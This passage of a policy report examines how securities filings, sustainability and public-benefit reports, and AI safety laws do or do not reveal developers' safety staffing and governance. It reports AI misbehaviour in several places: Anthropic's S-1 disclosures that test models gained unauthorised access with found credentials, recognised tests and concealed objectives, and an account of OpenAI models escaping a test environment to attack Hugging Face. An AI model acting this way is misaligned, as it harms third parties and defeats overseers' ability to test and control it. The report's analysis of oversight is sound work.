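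The final version of Item 106 requires less disclosure than the SEC first proposed. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Expanded And Accelerated Cybersecurity Disclosure By Public Companies* (2022) describes a proposed requirement that companies identify any directors with cybersecurity expertise, which the SEC later dropped. The SEC also replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" after companies argued that too much detail would help attackers. AI developers could make the same argument about their misuse classifiers.

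Item 106's cybersecurity disclosure requirements cover some of what an AI developer would call safety work. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft is a cybersecurity task, so a listed developer must explain who is in charge of it if the risk is material. The rule does not require the same explanation for testing whether the model deceives its users. It applies to annual reports, not the S-1, so Anthropic should first have to comply in early 2027.

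Companies must also report a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, within four business days of deciding that it is material. The US Attorney General can delay publication to protect national security or public safety. The SEC's definition covers only incidents that threaten the company's own information systems or the data on them, so if a developer's model broke into another company's network, the developer would probably not have to file under this item, although the victim might.

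These rules may soon change. In January 2026 SEC Chair Atkins ordered a review of Regulation S-K and invited comments until April. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that the regulation produces a great deal of "undisputably immaterial information" that buries what matters to investors. Commissioner Mark Uyeda suggested streamlining Item 106, according to Mondaq's *SEC soliciting comments on potential deregulation of public company disclosures*. In September the National Law Review expected a proposal that might cover both risk factors and cybersecurity (*A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*). By late November the SEC had proposed new rules on executive pay, but A&O Shearman described the wider review as still in progress. The first 10-Ks of Anthropic and SpaceX will therefore probably follow the existing rules.

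### Anthropic's 88 risk factors

Anthropic's public S-1 lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to a *Barron's* article carried by Mint. Many concern ordinary matters such as competition, keeping staff and the cost of data centres. The first risk factor is about safety. Anthropic writes that its models "have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave" in misaligned ways, including by taking harmful actions that nobody directed.

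The words "in the past" matter because companies often present a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred, which can expose them to lawsuits. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic also gives examples, disclosing that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

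Anthropic also admits that its tests have limits. Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft of the prospectus for Reuters in September, quote its warning that models' awareness of being tested places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with real users, so a good result is weaker evidence that it is safe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in the public version, Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Investors therefore could not assume from a rise in spending on tests that Anthropic knew more about its models than before.

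Anthropic says in its risk factors that its models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research", and warns that a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into future models. Because Claude does some of the safety work as well as being a subject of it, a count of safety researchers would leave out Claude's share, even if Anthropic published one. Anthropic also says that the pace of autonomous work could exceed what human reviewers can monitor.

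Anthropic treats the cost of safety as a risk in itself. In the September draft it called its safety efforts "resource-intensive", said the returns on them were unclear, and said it must divide limited funds between compute, expensive researchers and safety. It did not say how much it spent on safety, although it had announced that month that safety took about 6% of the compute used for its AI research in a sample week in July. It also told investors that frequent model releases drive its revenue, and that its models may improve faster than it can develop and check the corresponding safeguards. These statements describe a commercial reason to spend less on safety or to rush it, but investors cannot tell from them whether Anthropic's managers have done either.

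One figure in the filing is relevant to safeguards. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. *Barron's* thinks these customers probably include other AI labs that train their models on Claude's answers. The estimate gives investors some idea of how much revenue Anthropic could lose by enforcing its terms more strictly, though many of the violations may be unrelated to serious harm.

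### Candour or legal protection

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid" about a technology that its maker may find increasingly difficult to control. The admissions about past behaviour and unreliable tests support that view, because a much vaguer warning about new technology could have technically satisfied Item 105.

Listing many risks is also good legal practice. According to an older note from Lexis Practice Advisor, courts treat a company's optimistic forecast more leniently if it came with suitable warnings, a principle known as "bespeaks caution". A 1995 law gives listed companies similar protection, but it doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering. Lawyers therefore have good reason to add risk factors and little reason to remove them. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026)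 that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

The legal explanation doesn't fully account for the most specific admissions, since a plaintiff could quote them. Anthropic warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A commentary in The State of AI describes the company's dilemma. If it described the danger as its staff do, its opponents could cite a filing that concedes its main product might be catastrophic. If it used milder words, its researchers would be on record contradicting it.

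Anthropic appears to have chosen milder wording for the worst outcomes. According to Nolan, it says that concern about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" exists even "within our organization". That wording does not include the company's own view of how likely such outcomes are. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade. The close reading at thezvi found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem.

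Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic covers the risks AI poses to its shareholders but not the harm its products could do to everyone else. That is partly because Item 105 is about risks to an investment. One of his examples directly concerns safety work. Anthropic acknowledges that human oversight can fail under pressure to be more productive, and Chakravorti wants companies to say who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Investors might want to know this too, because paying for proper checking reduces a customer's productivity gain from AI.

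### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX wrote much less about risk than Anthropic did. The table's page counts for SpaceX and Anthropic's draft come from Wang and Soni, and those for Anthropic's public filing come from Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026).

| Prospectus | Pages of risk factors | Pages in total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
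| Anthropic, September draft | About 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, public version | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

The shares are approximate because the totals for the draft and for SpaceX cover only the main body of each document. SpaceX's 38 pages cover rockets and satellites as well as its Grok models. Meta's risk factors ran to about 15,600 words when it went public as Facebook in 2012, compared with Anthropic's 69,800, but a social network in 2012 had fewer such dangers to describe.

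The length of a risk factor section is a poor guide to its quality. JD Supra's *2026 Proxy Season Update* notes that the SEC discourages "kitchen sink" lists and wants risks specific to the company. A reader looking for safety work would learn more from one page on how a developer decides whether to release a model than from ten more pages on what could go wrong.

Alphabet and Meta update their risk factors annually. Since its annual report for 2018, Alphabet has warned that AI products can raise ethical, technological and legal problems and damage its brands. Meta's report for 2024 listed harmful content, misinformation and bias among the risks of its generative AI. These risks mainly concern products that offend or mislead people, rather than models that act against their developers' intentions.

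*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this emphasis is common. The study covered the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Its 539 documents included an annual report from every company and other documents in which companies discussed AI risks. A language model compared the relevant passages with a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification.

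Thirteen of the 100 largest companies, including Alphabet and Meta, develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. With so few companies, one more would have raised that share to 23%. The sample excludes Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX because none was publicly listed when the researchers drew it. Even so, Anthropic's choice to open its list of risks with past instances of misalignment was not the usual practice among large developers.

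The developers said more than other companies, acknowledging 8.1 of the 24 risks on average. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). They found no relationship between how severe 272 AI risk experts considered a risk and how often companies mentioned it (rank correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). None of the 100 largest companies acknowledged the danger of developers racing each other at the expense of safety. Anthropic's statements about its release schedule come close to describing it.

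The researchers also tried to match each risk with what the company was doing about it, but gave up because companies rarely provided enough detail. They could report only that 71 of the 100 largest companies mentioned some kind of mitigation. This doesn't show that the work isn't happening, since a company can manage a risk well without writing about it. Because the sample was global and included documents that companies wrote voluntarily, the result does show that the gap in Item 105 isn't limited to the United States or to SEC filings.

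### How much of the new disclosure is substantive

Companies write about AI risk far more often than they did a few years ago. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* found that discussion of these risks in US annual reports had expanded significantly, covering subjects from cybersecurity to hiring. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) measured both the growth and the quality of such statements in the United Kingdom, where companies must describe their principal risks in a strategic report.

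The study covered 9,821 annual reports published by 1,362 listed companies since 2020. A keyword search found 24,189 passages about AI. A language model then sorted these by type, such as risks or uses of AI, and rated each risk passage as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" would be boilerplate. A warning that AI regulation may affect the company's compliance duties would be moderate, because it identifies an area of risk but no mechanism. A substantive passage had to describe a specific mechanism and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The top rating therefore depends on information about countermeasures that Item 105 does not require.

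The share of reports mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports, or about one in ten of those that mentioned an AI risk, were rated substantive. Only seven reports in the whole collection described harm that AI had caused.

The 4.3% figure may understate how many reports contain anything useful, because each report received the rating that most of its risk passages had. One detailed paragraph among several vague ones would not have counted. The method was tested on 474 passages that one person had labelled. The model found 97% of the risk passages, and 82% of the passages it marked as risks were correct, but it agreed much less with the human labels on which kind of risk a passage described. The same person settled disagreements after seeing the model's answers, which may have inflated the agreement.

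Most of these companies use AI instead of developing it, and the sample excludes companies incorporated outside the United Kingdom, so it includes none of the large US developers. The US developers' risk factors can still be rated on the same scale. Anthropic's warning about models that recognise tests describes a specific mechanism, so it rates well above boilerplate. To earn the top rating, it would also have to describe a concrete control, such as how Anthropic detects when a model suspects a test, or what result would make Anthropic postpone a release.

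## Do sustainability and public-benefit reports cover AI safety?

Sustainability and public-benefit reports are a more natural place to look for safety work than risk factors, which deal with dangers to an investment, because they can also cover a company's effects on other people. The main rules are an EU directive on sustainability reporting, the international standard IFRS S1, and a Delaware law on companies whose charters name a public benefit.

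The same test works for all of these reports. If Brackwater cut its safety team from 400 people to 200 without announcing it, would someone who read its reports from before and after the cut find out?

### The EU's two-way test

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), adopted in 2022, requires large companies to report each year on environmental, social and governance matters. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) specify what the reports must contain. An outside firm must provide limited assurance on each report, which is a less thorough check than a financial audit.

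Companies choose which subjects to report using a test usually called double materiality. A subject is material if the company has, or could have, a significant effect on people or the environment, including through its products, or if the subject could significantly affect the company's finances. The financial test resembles the one for investor reports, but SEC filings have no equivalent of the test for effects on people and the environment. If criminals used Brackwater's model to attack a hospital, the harm to patients would count in the EU report even if Brackwater lost no money.

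For harm that has not yet happened, a company weighs likelihood and severity. Severity covers how grave the harm would be, how many people it would reach and how hard it would be to put right. Where human rights are at stake, severity takes precedence over likelihood. It would therefore be harder than under the US Supreme Court's test for a developer to leave out catastrophic misuse as improbable.

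No ESRS topic is called AI safety. The nearest, "consumers and end-users", covers personal safety, privacy and the protection of children, so it would cover harm from a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm. The patients in the hospital example may never have used the model, and they fit only loosely under another topic, "affected communities". Companies must write their own disclosures for material subjects that the standards miss, so a developer would still have to report on AI safety if it were material. The governance topic, "business conduct", includes whistleblower protection, which matters to safety staff who want to report a problem.

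The standards would still be unlikely to reveal Brackwater's cut. They require a breakdown of the workforce by gender, country and type of contract, but not by type of work. The 2023 version does require a company that describes a major action plan to state how much money it has allocated to that plan. If Brackwater had presented its safety team as such a plan and given a budget, readers might see the budget fall. If it had written only that it tests every model before release, it could repeat that statement the following year with half the staff.

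In February 2026 the EU published a directive, Omnibus I, that simplifies these rules. According to Nexio Projects' *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), about 80% of the companies previously covered no longer have to report under the ESRS. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that the directive also gives companies wider rights to withhold information and drops the planned standards for particular industries. Dropping those standards may matter more for AI safety than reducing the number of companies that must report, because a standard for software companies would have been an obvious place to require facts about model testing.

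### Which developers the directive covers

EU companies must now publish sustainability reports if they have more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees on average, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*. Companies that have not reported before must cover 2027 in their first reports, which are due in 2028.

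According to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive Published*, a group with a parent outside the EU must report if it has turnover above €450 million in the EU and an EU subsidiary or branch with turnover above €200 million. The reform did not change the timetable, so these groups will first report in 2029, for the 2028 financial year.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their EU sales, but the first threshold is low for companies of their size. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports third-quarter 2026 revenue of about $17 billion for Anthropic and about $10 billion for OpenAI, which would come to $68 billion and $40 billion over a year. With the euro at $1.15, the threshold is about $520 million, so Anthropic would pass it with 0.8% of its sales in the EU and OpenAI with 1.3%. Both deal with European customers through Irish companies, which could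 well pass the €200 million test too.

| Developer | Likely position | First financial year |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Covered as groups; large EU subsidiaries may have to report sooner | 2028 (2027 for subsidiaries) |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Very probably covered | 2028 |
| SpaceX | Possibly covered, through its Starlink internet service | 2028 |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Probably too small in the EU | None yet |
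| Mistral, a French developer | Covered once it passes both tests for EU companies | 2027 at the earliest |

Non-EU groups' reports will focus on the company's effects on people and the environment, the half of the test that is most useful for AI safety. But the EU subsidiary or branch has the duty to publish. If the parent refuses to supply the information, the subsidiary publishes what it has and states that the parent did not provide the rest. EU countries have until 19 March 2027 to put the new rules into national law, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

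### IFRS S1

The International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body of the IASB, issued IFRS S1 in 2023. The standard covers sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. As in ordinary investor reporting, the harm to the hospital's patients would count only through its effect on the developer.

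It goes further than the SEC's risk factors by requiring a company to describe how it manages each material risk, who oversees that risk, and which metrics it uses to monitor it. If Brackwater's managers judged misuse risk material and used the number of safety researchers to measure how well they were controlling it, that number would belong in the report. If Brackwater later replaced the metric, it would have to explain why and, where practicable, give a comparable figure for the previous year. Companies may leave out commercially sensitive information about opportunities, but not about risks.

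This works much like the management approach in segment reporting and has the same weakness. Brackwater could monitor misuse risk by counting blocked requests instead of researchers, and that count might rise in the year it halved the team. The standard also directs companies to consider older industry standards when they look for risks. The one for software covers subjects such as data security, privacy and service disruptions, but has no topic on models that behave in ways their makers did not intend.

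Governments and stock exchanges decide whether to require IFRS S1. The United States does not, so most frontier developers don't have to apply it at home. Hong Kong, where Zhipu and MiniMax are listed, has issued a local version and plans to have its large listed companies apply it by 2028, but most of the detail in the exchange's existing sustainability rules is about climate.

### What Delaware requires

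OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. Their directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires these companies to give their shareholders a statement about the benefit at least every two years.

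Unit of Impact's *Delaware* lists what the statement must contain: the objectives the board has set, the standards it has adopted to measure progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company met its objectives. A general declaration of good intentions is not enough, because the statement must include facts. But the board chooses both the objectives and the standards. Brackwater's board could adopt "advance the science of AI safety" as an objective and the number of published papers as the standard. Papers often appear a year or more after the research, so the first statement after the cut might report a record number of papers.

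Delaware law does not require the company to publish the statement or have anyone check it. A company can require public statements, more frequent statements or third-party certification in its charter or bylaws, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 366. Periodic statements and third-party certification*.

Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public benefit only if they hold enough shares. Counsel Stack's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* gives the minimum as 2% of the company or, for a listed company, $2 million in shares if that is less. At a company of Anthropic's size, $2 million is a tiny stake, and a large pension fund would hold far more. Members of the public who own no shares cannot bring such a suit, although they are the intended beneficiaries. Even a qualifying shareholder would need a reason to suspect that something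 had changed, and the statement might not provide one.

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Musk's xAI began as one in Nevada and dropped the designation in 2024, well before SpaceX bought it.

### Anthropic's public benefit report

Anthropic does more than Delaware requires by publishing its public benefit report and promising a new one each year. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), released in October, measures progress towards the benefit stated in the company's charter, which is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

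The report has five goals, which it calls pillars. The first is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", so that developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm. The second is that developers everywhere follow safe practices, backed by law. The others concern democracy and global stability, prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits. Judging by the contents list, the assessment of the first goal takes up three of about 20 pages.

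All five goals describe outcomes, and a safety team is only one possible way to achieve them. This choice is defensible because a smaller team with better tools can achieve more than a larger one, and Claude already does part of Anthropic's safety research. It also means that Anthropic could assess its progress on the first goal without reporting staff numbers or spending, since neither the goal nor Delaware law requires them.

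In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith" and promises concrete proof of progress. Many of the examples that follow describe what people have done with Claude. Security teams used it to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an aid group in Burkina Faso used it to turn clinic registers into dashboards, which flagged a rise in pneumonia cases. Finding software flaws has some bearing on safety, since defenders can repair them before attackers use them, but the number found reflects demand for Claude as much as Anthropic's care in building it.

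The safety chapter does disclose a shortcoming in its closing passage, which Davis quotes in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*: safeguards against attackers sometimes also block legitimate researchers and security staff. Anthropic runs programmes to verify these users, but a review can take days or weeks. This is useful evidence that safeguards inconvenience customers. A company would be less comfortable disclosing a cut in safety staff, which customers would be much less likely to notice themselves.

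Anthropic had already shown that it can produce a figure for safety work by announcing the share of its AI research compute that went to safety during one week in July. If each annual report gave that share, measured the same way over a full year, readers could follow it over time. They would also need the total compute, since safety work can grow even as its share falls if the total grows fast enough.

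The report closes with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trustees vote a single special share that carries no financial return. They elect three of the seven directors and help nominate a fourth, who also needs the approval of a committee that the founders are likely to control. Because the trustees have a say over the board and no money at stake, they are better placed than Anthropic's executives to criticise the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that they cannot make the board's everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of the directors. They are not auditors, so their commentary is best read as an informed opinion.

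Public-benefit spending will soon be easier to track than safety spending. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to a fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund may make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic says safety research will stay in the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its cost will therefore remain in the ordinary accounts, mixed with the cost of other research.

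### OpenAI's duties to two attorneys general

OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, has the same duty to its shareholders under section 366, as well as duties that come from its history as a charity. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for commitments. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control, and the Delaware attorney general said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security" (Delaware News, 2025).

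Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI must publish reports at least once a year that demonstrate progress towards its mission. This is twice as often as Delaware requires, and the reports are for the public. But the agreement does not define progress, and it requires no figures or outside check. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the statement around the time of the restructuring. The company could therefore fill much of a report with medical research and free access to ChatGPT.

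The attorney general has better access than the public. Senior executives must be available to meet with California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year, with "timely information" about operations. OpenAI must also give notice before any material change to the authority of its Safety and Security Committee, a group of Foundation directors that can halt the release of a model. This duty doesn't cover the staff whose work the committee relies on, so OpenAI could halve a safety team without giving notice. The attorney general would learn of the cut only by asking, from the news or from an executive who brought it up.

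OpenAI has closed several such teams. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* counts four in about two years (Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness). It relies on a blog for the count, and it describes the Preparedness team as dissolved shortly before July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General has since sued over the attack, alleging in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

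In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, called for the first annual report, due around the end of October, to cover eight subjects. One was the money, staff and technical access that the Safety and Security Committee receives. The coalition asked for specific numbers so that outsiders could track them over time, and said there was no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI. With these numbers, outsiders could see if OpenAI cut the committee's support, but not if it cut its own safety research, which is much larger and which the coalition's list does not single out.

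Outsiders learned some details of the committee's work from testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware law would have required OpenAI to publish this information.

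## What do AI safety laws make developers publish about staff, money and structure?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have laws specifically for frontier AI developers. These laws all require safety documents, and they deal mainly with policies, tests and incidents. Only the EU's rules refer directly to the staff, money and compute used for safety work, and most of the information under those rules goes to a regulator.

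The three state laws share most of their wording. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they are a de facto national standard because developers operate their models in those states as well as everywhere else. The laws apply only to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies that use less compute are not covered, however capable their models are. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

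The laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

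### California's frameworks

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It replaced a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

The main document California's SB 53 requires is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law's text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and protection of model weights. Only one is about the organisation itself, "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A developer could probably satisfy it by saying that a senior executive oversees the framework and reports to the board. The developer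 doesn't have to give staff numbers, a budget or an organisation chart.

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Whether this duty makes a reorganisation public depends on what the framework says. Suppose a developer moves its safety team under the head of research. If its framework promised an independent head of safety who reports to the chief executive, the developer would have to amend the framework and explain why, or break it. If the framework said only that "senior leaders" oversee safety, the developer could move the team and halve it without amending the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to leave such details out.

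When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to say how many people did the outside testing or how much compute those people had.

Developers send some documents only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Neither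 document has to describe the safety team, and both are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless they do so reasonably and in good faith. The ban covers voluntary statements and is separate from liability under securities law. If Brackwater cut its safety team from 400 to 200 people and kept telling the public that 400 were managing catastrophic risk, the attorney general could sue. Brackwater would have no statement to correct if it had never published a number.

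California law defines some safety staff as "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who report a breach of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Developers can inform covered employees of these rights by posting a notice at work or by writing to each of them every year and collecting acknowledgements. A company that writes to each of them could easily count them, but the law does not require it to report the number. Illinois has nearly identical rules, while New York's AI law has no section on whistleblowers.

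### Registration in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act. The required framework covers the same ten subjects as California's, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. This might produce fuller accounts of internal governance if the state enforces the requirement. Developers must also report critical incidents within 72 hours.

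The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the oversight office's costs. The statement gives the developer's names, its main address and New York offices, its major owners, and three people the state can contact. A private company such as OpenAI must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the past five years. If the company or its parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more, so a developer may have less to report after it goes public.

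A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. A takeover like SpaceX's purchase of xAI could therefore require a new filing, and so might replacing the employee who answers the regulator's questions. Moving Brackwater's safety team into Research would not require one. The state publishes a list of registered developers without their contact details.

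The office can ask for more than the law lists, since the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The law's non-exhaustive examples include information after an incident and copies of frameworks, but not staffing or budgets. The office could therefore arguably ask about team sizes without a new law, though developers might challenge that reading in court.

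From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require developers to file a nearly identical statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and renew it every year. The agency also decides what further information to require.

### Illinois's auditors

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making the state the first to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's requirements for frameworks and audits begin in January 2028. Skadden also notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws regulating AI developers. Illinois will let developers comply with a federal law instead if the state judges it equivalent and it also requires independent audits.

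The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework requirements. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site or restrict note-taking.

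The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. Of the provisions in the three state laws, this comes closest to requiring a check on whether a safety executive has real authority. An auditor could reasonably examine whether the head of safety can delay a release, whom that person reports to, and whether they have enough staff. The law does not require the auditor to publish numbers, and it mentions senior personnel but not the rest of the team.

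If Brackwater demoted its head of safety, the auditor might report it, but perhaps not until a year later. Brackwater would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general by the same deadline. It could redact trade secrets, which might include its staffing or compute plans, but it would normally have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why.

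### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Developers can show compliance by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. They may also show it in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, for instance by requesting information or recalling a model.

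The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a commitment on responsibility and resources. Developers must assign responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the company. The Code presumes that they have done so if they follow this arrangement:

- A board committee or independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives in charge of research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
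- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and does not run research or products.
- A further person or committee, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the system is adequate.

If Brackwater's reorganisation moved the monitoring executive's job from its head of safety to its head of research, the company could no longer rely on the presumption and would have to show in some other way that its responsibilities were clear. But the rule covers only one executive's position, so Brackwater could keep an independent chief risk officer with a handful of staff and move all its safety researchers into Research.

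The Code also requires the board and executives to oversee the resources given to the people with these responsibilities. The resources must be appropriate to the risks and include staff, money, information and compute. No state law has an equivalent requirement. But the Code sets no minimum and does not require developers to report the amounts to anyone, including the regulator.

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives much more than the public does. Developers must give it their unredacted framework, including a description of who is responsible for what. They must keep the framework up to date and send each revision within five business days of approving it, with a change log that explains how and why the framework changed. The AI Office would therefore learn of a reorganisation that moved one of the assigned responsibilities.

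Before releasing a model, a developer must also give the AI Office a Model Report. It must describe the access and other resources given to internal evaluation teams and outside evaluators, though the outside evaluators can send their part directly to the AI Office instead. For its most capable models, a developer must usually update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed. The next report might reveal Brackwater's cut if it fell on evaluation teams, but might not if it fell on alignment researchers who do not evaluate models. The AI Office can ask for records of key decisions about managing systemic risk, which might include a decision to shrink the team, but it would need a reason to ask.

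Developers have to publish only summaries of the framework and Model Report, and only "insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, so a developer can leave out what resources its evaluation teams had.

Much therefore depends on how closely the AI Office reads what it receives. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They praised its staff but said the team was too small and constantly faced urgent deadlines.

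### What Anthropic's change log shows

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how much a developer can disclose. Its change log goes back to the first version in September 2023. In 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would replace Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for the policy.

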